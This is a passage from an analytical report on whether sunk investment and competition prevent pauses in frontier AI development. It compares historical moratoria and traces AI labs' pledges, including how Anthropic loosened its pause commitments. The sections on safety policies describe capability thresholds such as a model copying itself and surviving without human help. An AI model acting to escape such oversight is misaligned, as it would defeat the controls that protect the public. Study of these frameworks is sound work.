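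That last factor makes timing important. A company that bought chips before anyone proposed a limit on training could claim to be surprised by one. The claim would be weaker if the company bought them after warning its investors that governments might restrict AI. A legislature could therefore protect its freedom to act later by announcing early that limits are possible, even if it doesn't yet know what they should be. xAI has not succeeded with the argument so far. The trial court refused to block the law while the case continued, and xAI appealed, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

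### The US government and the race with China

The federal government has more power than any state to regulate all American developers at once, but has mostly declined to use it. The Trump administration fears that large-scale regulation would make it harder to compete with China, according to Hindustan Times. President Trump has encouraged companies to police themselves, although Boston 25 News reports that he has expressed some openness to further guardrails. In December 2025, he ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome.

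In September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary, so an auditor who found a serious danger could not use it to make a company stop. The accord may still help a government that later wants to act, because officials who had seen the audits would know more about the danger.

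Competition explains the administration's position better than sunk investment does. If American companies had built nothing, the government would have even more reason to fear falling behind. But the two are hard to separate completely, because the data centres under construction are part of the lead the government wants to keep, and stopping them would also eliminate jobs and hurt investors.

Competition would be a weaker objection if China slowed down too. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. The channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either country trains. Neither could rely on the other's restraint without the kind of inspection described earlier.

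The government has also punished an AI company for being cautious, though not for slowing development. Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The label threatened Anthropic's business with both the Pentagon and military contractors. The dispute was still unresolved in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Anthropic's prospectus lists political backlash among the risks to its business.

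A company that wants to limit its technology has to consider how its government, rivals and investors will react. Pressure from the government doesn't depend on sunk costs, but a company with large bills can less easily afford to lose it as a major customer.

The government's position may be changing. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. In November 2026 the Democrats won back control of Congress and stressed the need to regulate AI. Amodei published his proposals for a federal law later that month, but such a law would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

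### Public opinion and lobbying

Elected officials who wanted to slow AI would probably have public support. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed 3,128 American adults in spring 2025. About 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible even if this meant fewer rules.

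That autumn, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. Of these, 64% thought that nobody should develop it until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The majority view is close to the strong form of the precautionary principle because it puts the burden of proof on the developer.

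Neither poll asked whether people would accept a specific loss, such as a cure arriving a year later or a smaller pension, and support might have been lower if they had. The Gallup question also combined AI safety with data security, which many people want for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. The results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that governments have avoided strict rules because voters demanded speed.

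Many voters care more about other issues, whereas a few companies and investors care intensely about AI rules. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. It opposed Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law, when he ran for Congress. But the industry doesn't lobby for only one side. In 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

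Past investment probably affects governments most through lobbying. A hundred million dollars is a large sum in an election but only about 0.01% of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments. If a company with commitments of that size expected a rule to leave its chips idle for even a few weeks, it could rationally spend far more than $100 million to block the rule. Before the company signed its contracts, the same rule would have cost it much less, so it would have had less reason to oppose the rule.

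## Moratoria and phase-outs in other fields

Governments have sometimes closed industries as a precaution, even after companies had invested heavily in them. Germany has shut down all its nuclear power stations, and governments have ended nearly all production of the chemicals that do the most damage to the ozone layer. Scientists and officials have also halted several kinds of research that had attracted little investment, with mixed results. Supporters of an AI pause cite such precedents, including in a 2023 open letter. The table compares six of them.

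| Case | Money already invested | Who had to stop | Ease of checking | Who called for the halt | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Little | Molecular biologists everywhere | Hard, except through published results | Leading researchers | Seven months | A conference that replaced the halt with rules |
| H5N1 bird flu, 2012 | Little | A few laboratories | Fairly easy in a small field | The researchers themselves | A year, instead of 60 days | The researchers declared it over |
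| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Little | About 20 projects | Easy, through grant records | US government | Three years and two months | A new review process |
| Heritable genome editing, 2015 | Little | Any capable laboratory | Hard | Scientists, alongside many national laws | Continues | Nothing, though one scientist broke it in 2018 |
| German nuclear power, 2011 | A great deal | Four companies | Very easy | Government, with wide public support | Permanent | Nothing |
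| Ozone-depleting chemicals, 1987 | A great deal | Chemical companies in many countries | Fairly easy | Scientists, then governments | Permanent | Nothing |

### Halts with little money at stake

Recombinant DNA technology joins genes from different organisms. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and a small group of colleagues decided to ask other scientists to stop some of this work because they worried that it might create dangerous microbes. Time's *Doomsday* explains that they named only the experiments they considered most dangerous, which used animal tumour viruses or could make bacteria more toxic or more drug-resistant. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre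 in California, and agreed that research should resume under strict guidelines.

Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, credits the conference's success partly to the scientists having raised the alarm themselves. The public trusted them because they were restricting their own work, and they settled the matter before a lasting opposition could form. They also preferred writing the rules themselves to having outsiders write them. Berg doubts that the same approach would work for later controversies, which often involve economic self-interest and deep moral disagreement.

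The dates support his point about money. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and one of the inventors co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Anyone calling for a moratorium a few years later would have had to persuade investors as well as professors.

In 2004, Berg judged that the scientists who saw no danger had been right, since hundreds of millions of experiments had caused no documented harm to public health. The false alarm did little harm because the halt was short and covered only some experiments.

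The H5N1 halt also began with the researchers. This bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. In 2011 two teams altered it so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for humans. In January 2012, 39 researchers, including the leaders of both teams, agreed to stop such work for 60 days. They extended the halt and ended it after a year.

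CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reports that one team leader, Ron Fouchier, planned to restart part of his work within weeks. The other, Yoshihiro Kawaoka, had to wait because the US government funded his research and had not finished its guidelines. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist, called the decision to end the moratorium "premature and irresponsible" because nobody had independently assessed the risks and benefits. The moratorium lasted six times as long as planned, but people who wanted to resume the work declared it over without that assessment.

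In October 2014 the US government paused funding for gain-of-function experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread. Federal laboratories had recently mishandled anthrax and H5N1 and found forgotten vials of smallpox. The government promised to keep the pause until it had a new policy, and commissioned the kind of risk assessment that the H5N1 researchers had lacked.

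That assessment arrived in April 2016, but the National Institutes of Health, the main funder, did not lift its pause until December 2017. More than half of the pause came after officials had the analysis. The delay was tolerable because few researchers were waiting. The Congressional Research Service counted 18 affected grants or contracts, while one institute alone had issued 1,008 grants in a year. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* gives a later count of 21 projects, 10 of which received exceptions. An AI company paying rent on idle chips would have much more reason to fight a halt whose length depended on how quickly officials worked.

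*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) finds that the new review process covered only federally funded work and examined only four projects in seven years. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 thought their institutions did research that might fall under it. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or the process missed most of the research it was meant to catch. In July 2026 the government replaced the process with a policy that bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

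Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in ways its descendants can inherit. In 2015 an international meeting of scientists concluded that using it to create a child would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed to its use. Many countries already banned it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Several American scientists had known or suspected what he was planning, but none stopped him.

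He Jiankui broke the norm even though no industry had invested billions of dollars in gene-edited children. He wanted to be first, and he needed only a small team that could work in secret. In 2019 a group of scientists that included Berg called for a formal moratorium, under which countries would promise not to allow the practice for perhaps five years. His breach did not start a race, and most researchers have held back since then.

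### Phase-outs with a great deal of money at stake

Germany's government agreed with the power companies in 2002 to phase out nuclear energy. Each reactor could still produce a set amount of electricity, so its owner could earn back more of the investment before closing it. In late 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives. A few months later, after the Fukushima accident, it reversed the extension, immediately closed eight reactors and set closing dates for the other nine. The last three closed in April 2023, a few months late because of an energy crisis.

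The companies sued but could not stop the closures. The Federal Constitutional Court (2016) found the accelerated exit unreasonable only in part, because two companies could no longer use up substantial parts of their 2002 allowances. The court also held that the constitution can protect investments that owners made because they trusted existing law. Parliament offered up to €1 billion in compensation in 2018, but the court rejected that law as inadequate in 2020 (World Nuclear News, *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*).

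In 2021 the government settled for about €2.4 billion. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion and RWE €880 million, mostly for electricity they could no longer sell. EnBW received €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million for investments they had made after the 2010 extension. In return, the companies dropped their lawsuits, and the closing dates stayed the same, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros*.

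The nuclear exit may not have made Germans safer. Coal plants replaced some of the lost electricity, and economists have linked the extra air pollution to additional deaths. This fits Sunstein's argument that precaution against one danger can increase another.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a better example of successful precaution. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. Chemists had warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the protocol before researchers had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole, and its preamble refers to "precautionary measures".

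The first version of the Montreal Protocol required rich countries to cut their production and use of the main CFCs by only half by the end of the 1990s. As the evidence grew stronger, governments agreed to a complete phase-out by 1996 for rich countries and 2010 for developing ones. Every country has now joined the treaty, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, opposed regulation for years before accepting international limits in 1986. In 1988, after a scientific panel confirmed that CFCs were destroying ozone, it promised to stop making them. DuPont was developing substitutes that it could sell at higher prices, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol kept rivals from undercutting it with cheap CFCs. The substitutes were not yet ready for many uses in 1987, so the agreement also helped create the market that made them worth developing.

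### What compensation, transition periods and substitutes did

Compensation can persuade a company to accept a decision that is good for society but bad for its owners. In the earlier example, at a 5% chance of harm, finishing the model is worth minus 40 to society but plus 100 to the company, because the company would pay for only part of the harm. If the government paid the company 100 to stop, society would still be 40 better off, because the payment only moves money from taxpayers to shareholders.

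But a company that expected the payment would have nothing to lose by building the data centre, even if it knew the government would probably stop the project. The German settlement limited this problem by covering only part of the companies' losses. E.ON had invested several hundred million euros to extend the lives of its reactors, according to FluxEnergie's *E.ON welcomes ruling by Federal Constitutional Court*, but recovered only €42.5 million.

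Full compensation would also cost much more for frontier AI. The whole German settlement is roughly what Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI for a month of computing. Covering even a tenth of Anthropic's $681.6 billion in firmer commitments would cost about $68 billion.

Transition periods reduce the losses instead of compensating for them. Germany's 2002 agreement let companies use up much of the value of their reactors. The Montreal Protocol mainly restricted new CFCs, so people could keep their old refrigerators. Developing countries had about ten extra years and have received more than $4 billion from a fund financed by rich countries to help convert their factories. But the harm continues during the transition. That was acceptable for CFCs, whose damage built up gradually, but would be much less acceptable if the next AI model might cause a catastrophe.

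Substitutes let a company keep earning money after it stops the dangerous activity. A German official thought the nuclear settlement was cheaper than expected because the energy industry had turned to renewables. An AI company's closest substitute for training a new model is using the same chips to run its existing models for customers. This makes pausing training easier than closing a reactor, which has no other use. The substitute works less well for a long halt, because nobody can yet sell a model that does everything the next frontier model would do and is known to be safe.

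The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined. This made it less attractive for a country to stay out and take the members' customers, much as a fine for racing would in the prisoner's dilemma. Restricting chip exports might give governments similar leverage over AI, but only if the countries that make advanced chips agreed to it.

### Whether a pause stores up a sudden jump

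Some critics of an AI pause fear that chips would keep improving during it, so that when it ended, developers could immediately train a much larger model than they could have before. They call this unused capacity a "hardware overhang".

Suppose the computing power available for training triples every year. Without a pause, developers would train models with 3 times today's computing power after one year and 9 times after two. With a two-year pause, they would go straight from today's level to 9 times as much. Researchers would not have studied the intermediate model, and the public would have had no time to adapt to it.

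The danger in this example comes from the size of the step. Developers reach 9, the most powerful model, no sooner than they would have without the pause. A government could make the step smaller by lifting the pause gradually, for example with the kind of speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo propose.

In 2023 a researcher examined several hundred graphs of progress in other technologies, looking for overhangs. An overhang would appear as a steady trend, a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a ban, and then unusually fast growth due to better components. The researcher found no clear example.

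The land speed record came closest to catching up with its earlier trend after a pause that had no technical cause. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, and it did not properly resume until 1963, when drivers began using jet engines developed for aircraft. The record then rose very quickly for two years, but it did not quite return to its old trend and soon stalled again. Optical cables did catch up after a pause, but that pause was caused by technical difficulties, not a ban.

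The researcher suggested several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and the Asilomar scientists likewise replaced their moratorium with strict rules. Investors and talented people may leave the field during a ban, and component makers may slow down if they lose a major customer.

That last reason applies less to AI companies that have signed long contracts. Anthropic's suppliers would keep delivering chips during a short pause, and the company would have to pay for most of them. These contracts therefore make a hardware overhang more likely. But the extra chips could make the pause more useful if the company used them for safety research, as in Gan's model.

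Critics replied that the search could not prove much because only graphs that include a pause can test the claim, and governments rarely pause an important technology and then let it resume. One critic suggested warships as a better example. A 1922 treaty limited battleships while aircraft kept improving, and by 1945 the United States had roughly eight times as much aircraft-carrier strength as before the war. Others answered that a war with Japan would have led to a huge building programme anyway, and that the available figures on naval tonnage contain large errors.

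Critics also pointed out that AI researchers have often made rapid progress as soon as better chips became available. This evidence is more direct than the evidence from racing cars, but it comes from periods when AI development had not been paused.

There was no obvious jump in progress after the research halts either. Useful products from recombinant DNA took longer to arrive than scientists had predicted at Asilomar. After the gain-of-function pause, the director of the National Institutes of Health described the 11 projects that had remained frozen as "probably obsolete". These fields depended much less on computing power than AI does, so they are weak evidence against an overhang.

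### How frontier AI differs from these cases

None of the six cases combines the features that make frontier AI hard to slow down. Nuclear power and CFCs involved large investments, but nobody expected the leading company in either industry to gain a lasting advantage over every other country. The scientists at Asilomar competed for discoveries and prizes, but few had investors to repay. The US government paused gain-of-function research by withholding grants, but it could not pause frontier AI that way because private companies fund most of it.

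Checking compliance is also harder for AI than it was in the cases with large investments. Anyone can see whether a nuclear power station is running. In 2018 scientists detected unexpected emissions of a banned CFC by measuring the air, and later traced much of the gas to eastern China. A large data centre is easy to find, but an outsider can't easily tell whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers. Unlike reactors or refrigerators, AI systems may also help to build their successors.

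The cases still show that large investments don't always prevent precaution, but not how much difference investment usually makes. In both cases with large investments, governments passed binding laws and spent years on the transition, whereas three of the four research halts relied at least partly on scientists' restraint. The laws may be why the phase-outs lasted despite the investment.

The conclusion also depends on which cases are chosen. Companies kept selling leaded petrol and asbestos for decades after doctors warned about them, and anyone who started with those two industries would conclude that investors can delay precaution that long. A fairer test would cover every serious call for a halt, including the failed ones that few people remember.

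## Pledges and petitions to slow AI, 2018 to early 2026

Like most of the research moratoria, most attempts to slow AI between 2018 and early 2026 relied on developers to restrain themselves. The earliest attempts came from companies with few investors and hardly any customers.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In April 2018, OpenAI, then still a nonprofit, published its charter. It promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger for the promise would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

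In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, danger falls when there are fewer teams and when each team minds less if another wins. OpenAI's charter promise to join forces with a rival would achieve both if kept. But OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to building AGI, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI thought advocacy alone would give it too little influence, so the charter also committed it to staying at the cutting edge, and it would never have to keep the promise if it stayed ahead.

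In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the charter's clause on helping a competitor as a safeguard against racing, along with a cap on shareholder returns. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) doesn't mention the clause. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further", but he doesn't specify what would trigger them or offer to help a competitor. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company had not formally withdrawn the promise.

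OpenAI's pledge to stop competing and help another project would now be much harder to keep. A nonprofit with no shareholders could have stopped competing at little financial cost, but OpenAI now has investors who expect a return. Its chips are less of an obstacle, because it could let the other project use them.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. It published only the smallest of four versions at first because it feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news and spam. It released the others in stages, ending with the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

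OpenAI gave up very little by delaying the release, which it could not have reversed. It had already trained the model, had no customers waiting for it, and could watch how people used the smaller versions in the meantime.

Altman now calls the worry behind the GPT-2 delay "misplaced", but credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, the practice of releasing increasingly capable systems so that society can adapt to each one. The harmless outcome doesn't show that the delay was a bad decision, just as a year without an accident doesn't show that buying insurance was foolish. Unlike the delay, iterative deployment relies on people learning about a model's dangers by being exposed to it, so it works only if they can recover from whatever goes wrong.

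Altman still promises "erring on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty". This is close to the weak form of the precautionary principle, but he is discussing what users may do with OpenAI's products, not when the company should stop training models.

### The open letter of March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI developers to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if developers could not arrange the pause quickly.

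The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not stop other AI research or the use of products already on sale, so the request was narrower than many people assumed. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large collections of chips, liability for harm and public funding for safety research.

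The letter's protocols were to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which is the strong form of the precautionary principle. A footnote cited in support an international principle that AI should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk", which is a much easier test to meet. A model with a 1% chance of helping to cause a disaster might pass this easier test if the benefits were large enough, but few people would call that model safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

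The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed the open letter, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The Decoder reported that Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and three DeepMind researchers also signed. By August 2026 the letter had 31,810 signatures. Employees who signed could not make their companies pause, and the letter did not explain how to verify a pause.

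Critics objected for very different reasons:

- Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.
- The first paper in the letter's reference list was by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. They objected that the letter dwelt on imaginary future minds and neglected harms that AI companies were already causing.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt.
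- Others expected Chinese developers, or American ones that ignored the letter, to catch up.

No leading developer announced a pause. In May, Google said it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4. In July, Anthropic released Claude 2, Meta published the weights of Llama 2, and Musk launched his AI company, xAI. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI's own schedule may therefore have led it to do roughly what the letter asked. The company kept selling GPT-4 and building new products on it.

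Developers did some of the safety work anyway. Seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July, and Anthropic published its first safety policy on 19 September, three days before the proposed six-month pause would have ended. But they did not produce the joint, independently audited protocols that the signatories wanted.

### Whether the time would have been useful

Amodei later judged that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. His case is mainly about technical research, and it is strong on that point, because models that weak could have taught researchers little.

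Much of the work the signatories proposed, such as designing audits, setting up regulators and writing liability laws, didn't require more capable models. These institutions take years to build, and Amodei now argues that pacing AI development would give society more time for public deliberation. In 2026 he was still asking for outside evaluators with access to AI companies and for a legal way to coordinate. Both might have been in place by then if governments had started on them in 2023.

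Anthropic's policy partly supports this reply, because its staff wrote detailed tests and safeguards that year using the models they had. But they did so without stopping training. A six-month pause would have helped only if it made governments and companies work harder on institutions than they otherwise would have. It might also have led people to treat the issue as settled.

A pause in 2023 would have cost developers less than a later one, because they had ordered far fewer chips. On Amodei's account, they would also have learned less from it.

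### Precaution as a conditional promise

Under frontier safety policies, a dangerous capability triggers safeguards, or a stop if the safeguards aren't ready, so no one has to choose a date for a pause. In Manson's terms, the dangerous capability is the damage condition, test results supply the knowledge condition, and the safeguard or stop is the remedy.

Anthropic (2023) based its policy on the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Level 2 covered the models of the time. Level 3 would apply if a model substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe, or passed half of a set of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic counted thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as a catastrophe. It would protect a level 3 model's weights against theft before training the model further, and test the model's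 resistance to misuse before releasing it.

Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold. This measure combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. The warning threshold was meant to be one-sixth of the dangerous level. In the worst case, a model just below the threshold at one test would be at nearly four times the threshold by the next. The dangerous level would still be about 1.5 times higher (6 ÷ 4), and Anthropic would stop training if its safeguards weren't ready. If a model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

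Anthropic also said, "We will manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training". Such planning addresses the problem of committed costs, because a company that expects a pause can keep more cash or sign contracts that are easier to cancel. Anthropic would still have some income during a pause, since its partners would keep access to existing models.

The promise was unusually firm about competition. Anthropic said that if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It described one exception, an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help stop. Even then, it would loosen its rules only after consulting governments.

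Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, calls the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". But only Anthropic could enforce the commitment, and its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, without needing the trust's consent.

### The Seoul commitments and the policies that followed

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own, and four more joined later. They promised to define the level at which risks would be intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Governments had arranged the agreement but had no power to enforce it.

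By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them, and the table gives some of its counts.

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on how people can use a model | 12 |
| A way to change the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
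| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to find a model's full capabilities | 7 |

Every company kept the right to change its policy. Only six, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, set conditions for halting both development and deployment. Four set no conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI set conditions for halting deployment only, so they did not specify when they would stop training a dangerous model.

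The pledges also vary a lot in wording. Meta said it would stop development if a model reached its critical risk threshold and the company could not reduce the danger. Amazon said only that its developers would "apply appropriate safeguards" once a model crossed a threshold.

### How Anthropic loosened its policy

Anthropic revised its policy several times before it dropped the promise to pause. In October 2024 it replaced the threshold for self-copying with a "checkpoint" that led to further tests and preparation rather than automatically triggering stricter safeguards. It also removed the sixfold buffer because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure. In March 2025 it gave up its commitment to define the tests for each level before reaching the level below.

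In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its level 3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as employees with special access. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic put level 3 into effect the same month, so a critic could say that it had weakened the standard just before having to meet it. Even so, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the central commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

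Level 3 is the clearest success of the conditional approach. Anthropic introduced the safeguards without being sure that its models had crossed the biological threshold. Anthropic (2026) calls this "a precautionary approach" and says the costs were reasonable. The safeguards included filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers. The threshold required better safeguards rather than an end to training, and the company had them ready, so it could keep its promise without giving up its next model.

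Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. The table compares what the two versions promised in different situations if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate.

| Situation | 2023 version | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a significant lead | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay until they are ready or the lead is gone |
| Every close rival has strong safeguards | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay until Anthropic matches those rivals |
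| A close rival is careless | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | No promise to delay |

Anthropic's new promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) offers other measures for when a rival is careless. The company will publish safety goals, grade itself on them, and report on its models' risks every three to six months, in some cases with outside review. It also recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models won't cause a catastrophe. That puts the burden of proof on developers, as the strong form of the precautionary principle does, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

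### Anthropic's reasons and the criticism

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The first was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but those results were also ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

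It also said that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than safety, and that it might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, the research organisation RAND thinks protecting a model against the most capable states is not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Competition made these problems worse. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the developer that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

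Whether a pause by one company would make the world less safe depends on where the danger comes from. In Gan's model, one company's restraint lowers the industry's risk somewhat even if its rivals carry on. Anthropic's argument works only if its research and influence protect people more than its own models endanger them. Anthropic may be right that they do, but it has an obvious interest in believing so.

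Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the new version in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset about the loss of "hard commitments", but pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The 2024 and 2025 revisions did allow weaker safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without them. The emergency exception in the 2023 version was much narrower, so people who relied on that version had good reason to expect a firmer commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, also describes the original policy as a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards weren't ready.

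Critics can also object that Anthropic gave up the promise in the situation where it mattered most. The leading developers are so close together that a careless rival is likely. Anthropic also knew about competition before 2026, since it had promised in 2023 not to use other companies' models as an excuse.

The new version fits the stag hunt better than the old one because Anthropic's restraint now depends on its rivals' restraint. But the company requires strong evidence about every close competitor and admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Without inspections, it could rarely be confident enough to slow down.

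Anthropic could have kept the old wording and defined the higher levels so loosely that any company would pass. It says it rejected that option because loose definitions would have undermined the policy's purpose. Openly weakening the promise at least lets outsiders see what they can't rely on. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

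Campaigners asked for more in 2025 than in 2023. That October, the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The statement had 134,015 signatures by August 2026, about four times as many as the 2023 letter.

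Scientists had set almost the same two conditions for heritable genome editing in 2015. Using conditions avoids the problem with a fixed period such as six months, which might be too short or end before anyone had learned anything. But the conditions are difficult to apply. Experts disagree sharply about the dangers of AI, so requiring scientific consensus could make a temporary ban permanent. The statement also doesn't specify who would measure consensus or public support.

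The ban would have required less of developers in the short term than the 2023 letter did, because they could have kept training models that fell short of superintelligence. The hard part would have been deciding when a model was getting too close to superintelligence, and companies would have had a reason to say that their next model was not. No government with a leading AI industry had adopted the ban by early 2026.

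### Whether promises weakened as the money grew

The table lists the main pledges and petitions alongside financial figures for leading developers at the time. Most of the figures are investments or company valuations, which show what owners stood to lose rather than what they had already spent.

| Date | Pledge or petition | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | OpenAI promises to help a safer rival | Donations, with no shareholders |
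| 2019 | OpenAI delays publishing GPT-2 | $1 billion from Microsoft, partway through the delay |
| March 2023 | Open letter asks for a six-month pause | A reported $10 billion from Microsoft to OpenAI that January |
| September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause without adequate safeguards | Anthropic worth about $4 billion |
| May 2024 | Companies at Seoul promise limits on intolerable risks | OpenAI worth over $80 billion |
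| October 2025 | Statement asks for a ban on superintelligence | OpenAI worth about $500 billion |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause regardless of rivals | Anthropic worth about $380 billion |
| April 2026 | OpenAI leaves its 2018 promise out of its new principles | OpenAI and Anthropic each worth about $800 billion |

The April 2026 valuations come from Desmarais (2026), *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. Anthropic's valuation rose more than ninetyfold between the two versions of its policy in the table. Both companies weakened their promises as they grew, which is what the earlier economic models predict.

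In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. None of the seven governance commitments in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy concerns finances. Seven months later, the company could still afford a short pause, but its contracts had made a long one much harder.

Other evidence doesn't fit an explanation based on money alone. Developers ignored the 2023 letter when they had far less invested than they do now. Safety policies became more common in 2024 and 2025, while spending was rising quickly. Under version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay when it has a significant lead. A company worried mainly about its bills would want to avoid that delay too, because it has to pay its suppliers whether or not it is ahead. This suggests that competition was a large part of the reason, although a promise that applies only in an unlikely situation is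 easy to make.

Promises about distant events are also easier to make. In 2018 nobody knew whether AGI would arrive within decades, and in 2023 Anthropic had not yet written the safeguards for its highest safety levels. As the models improved, both companies had to consider what keeping their promises would involve, and they might have weakened those promises even if they had raised very little money.

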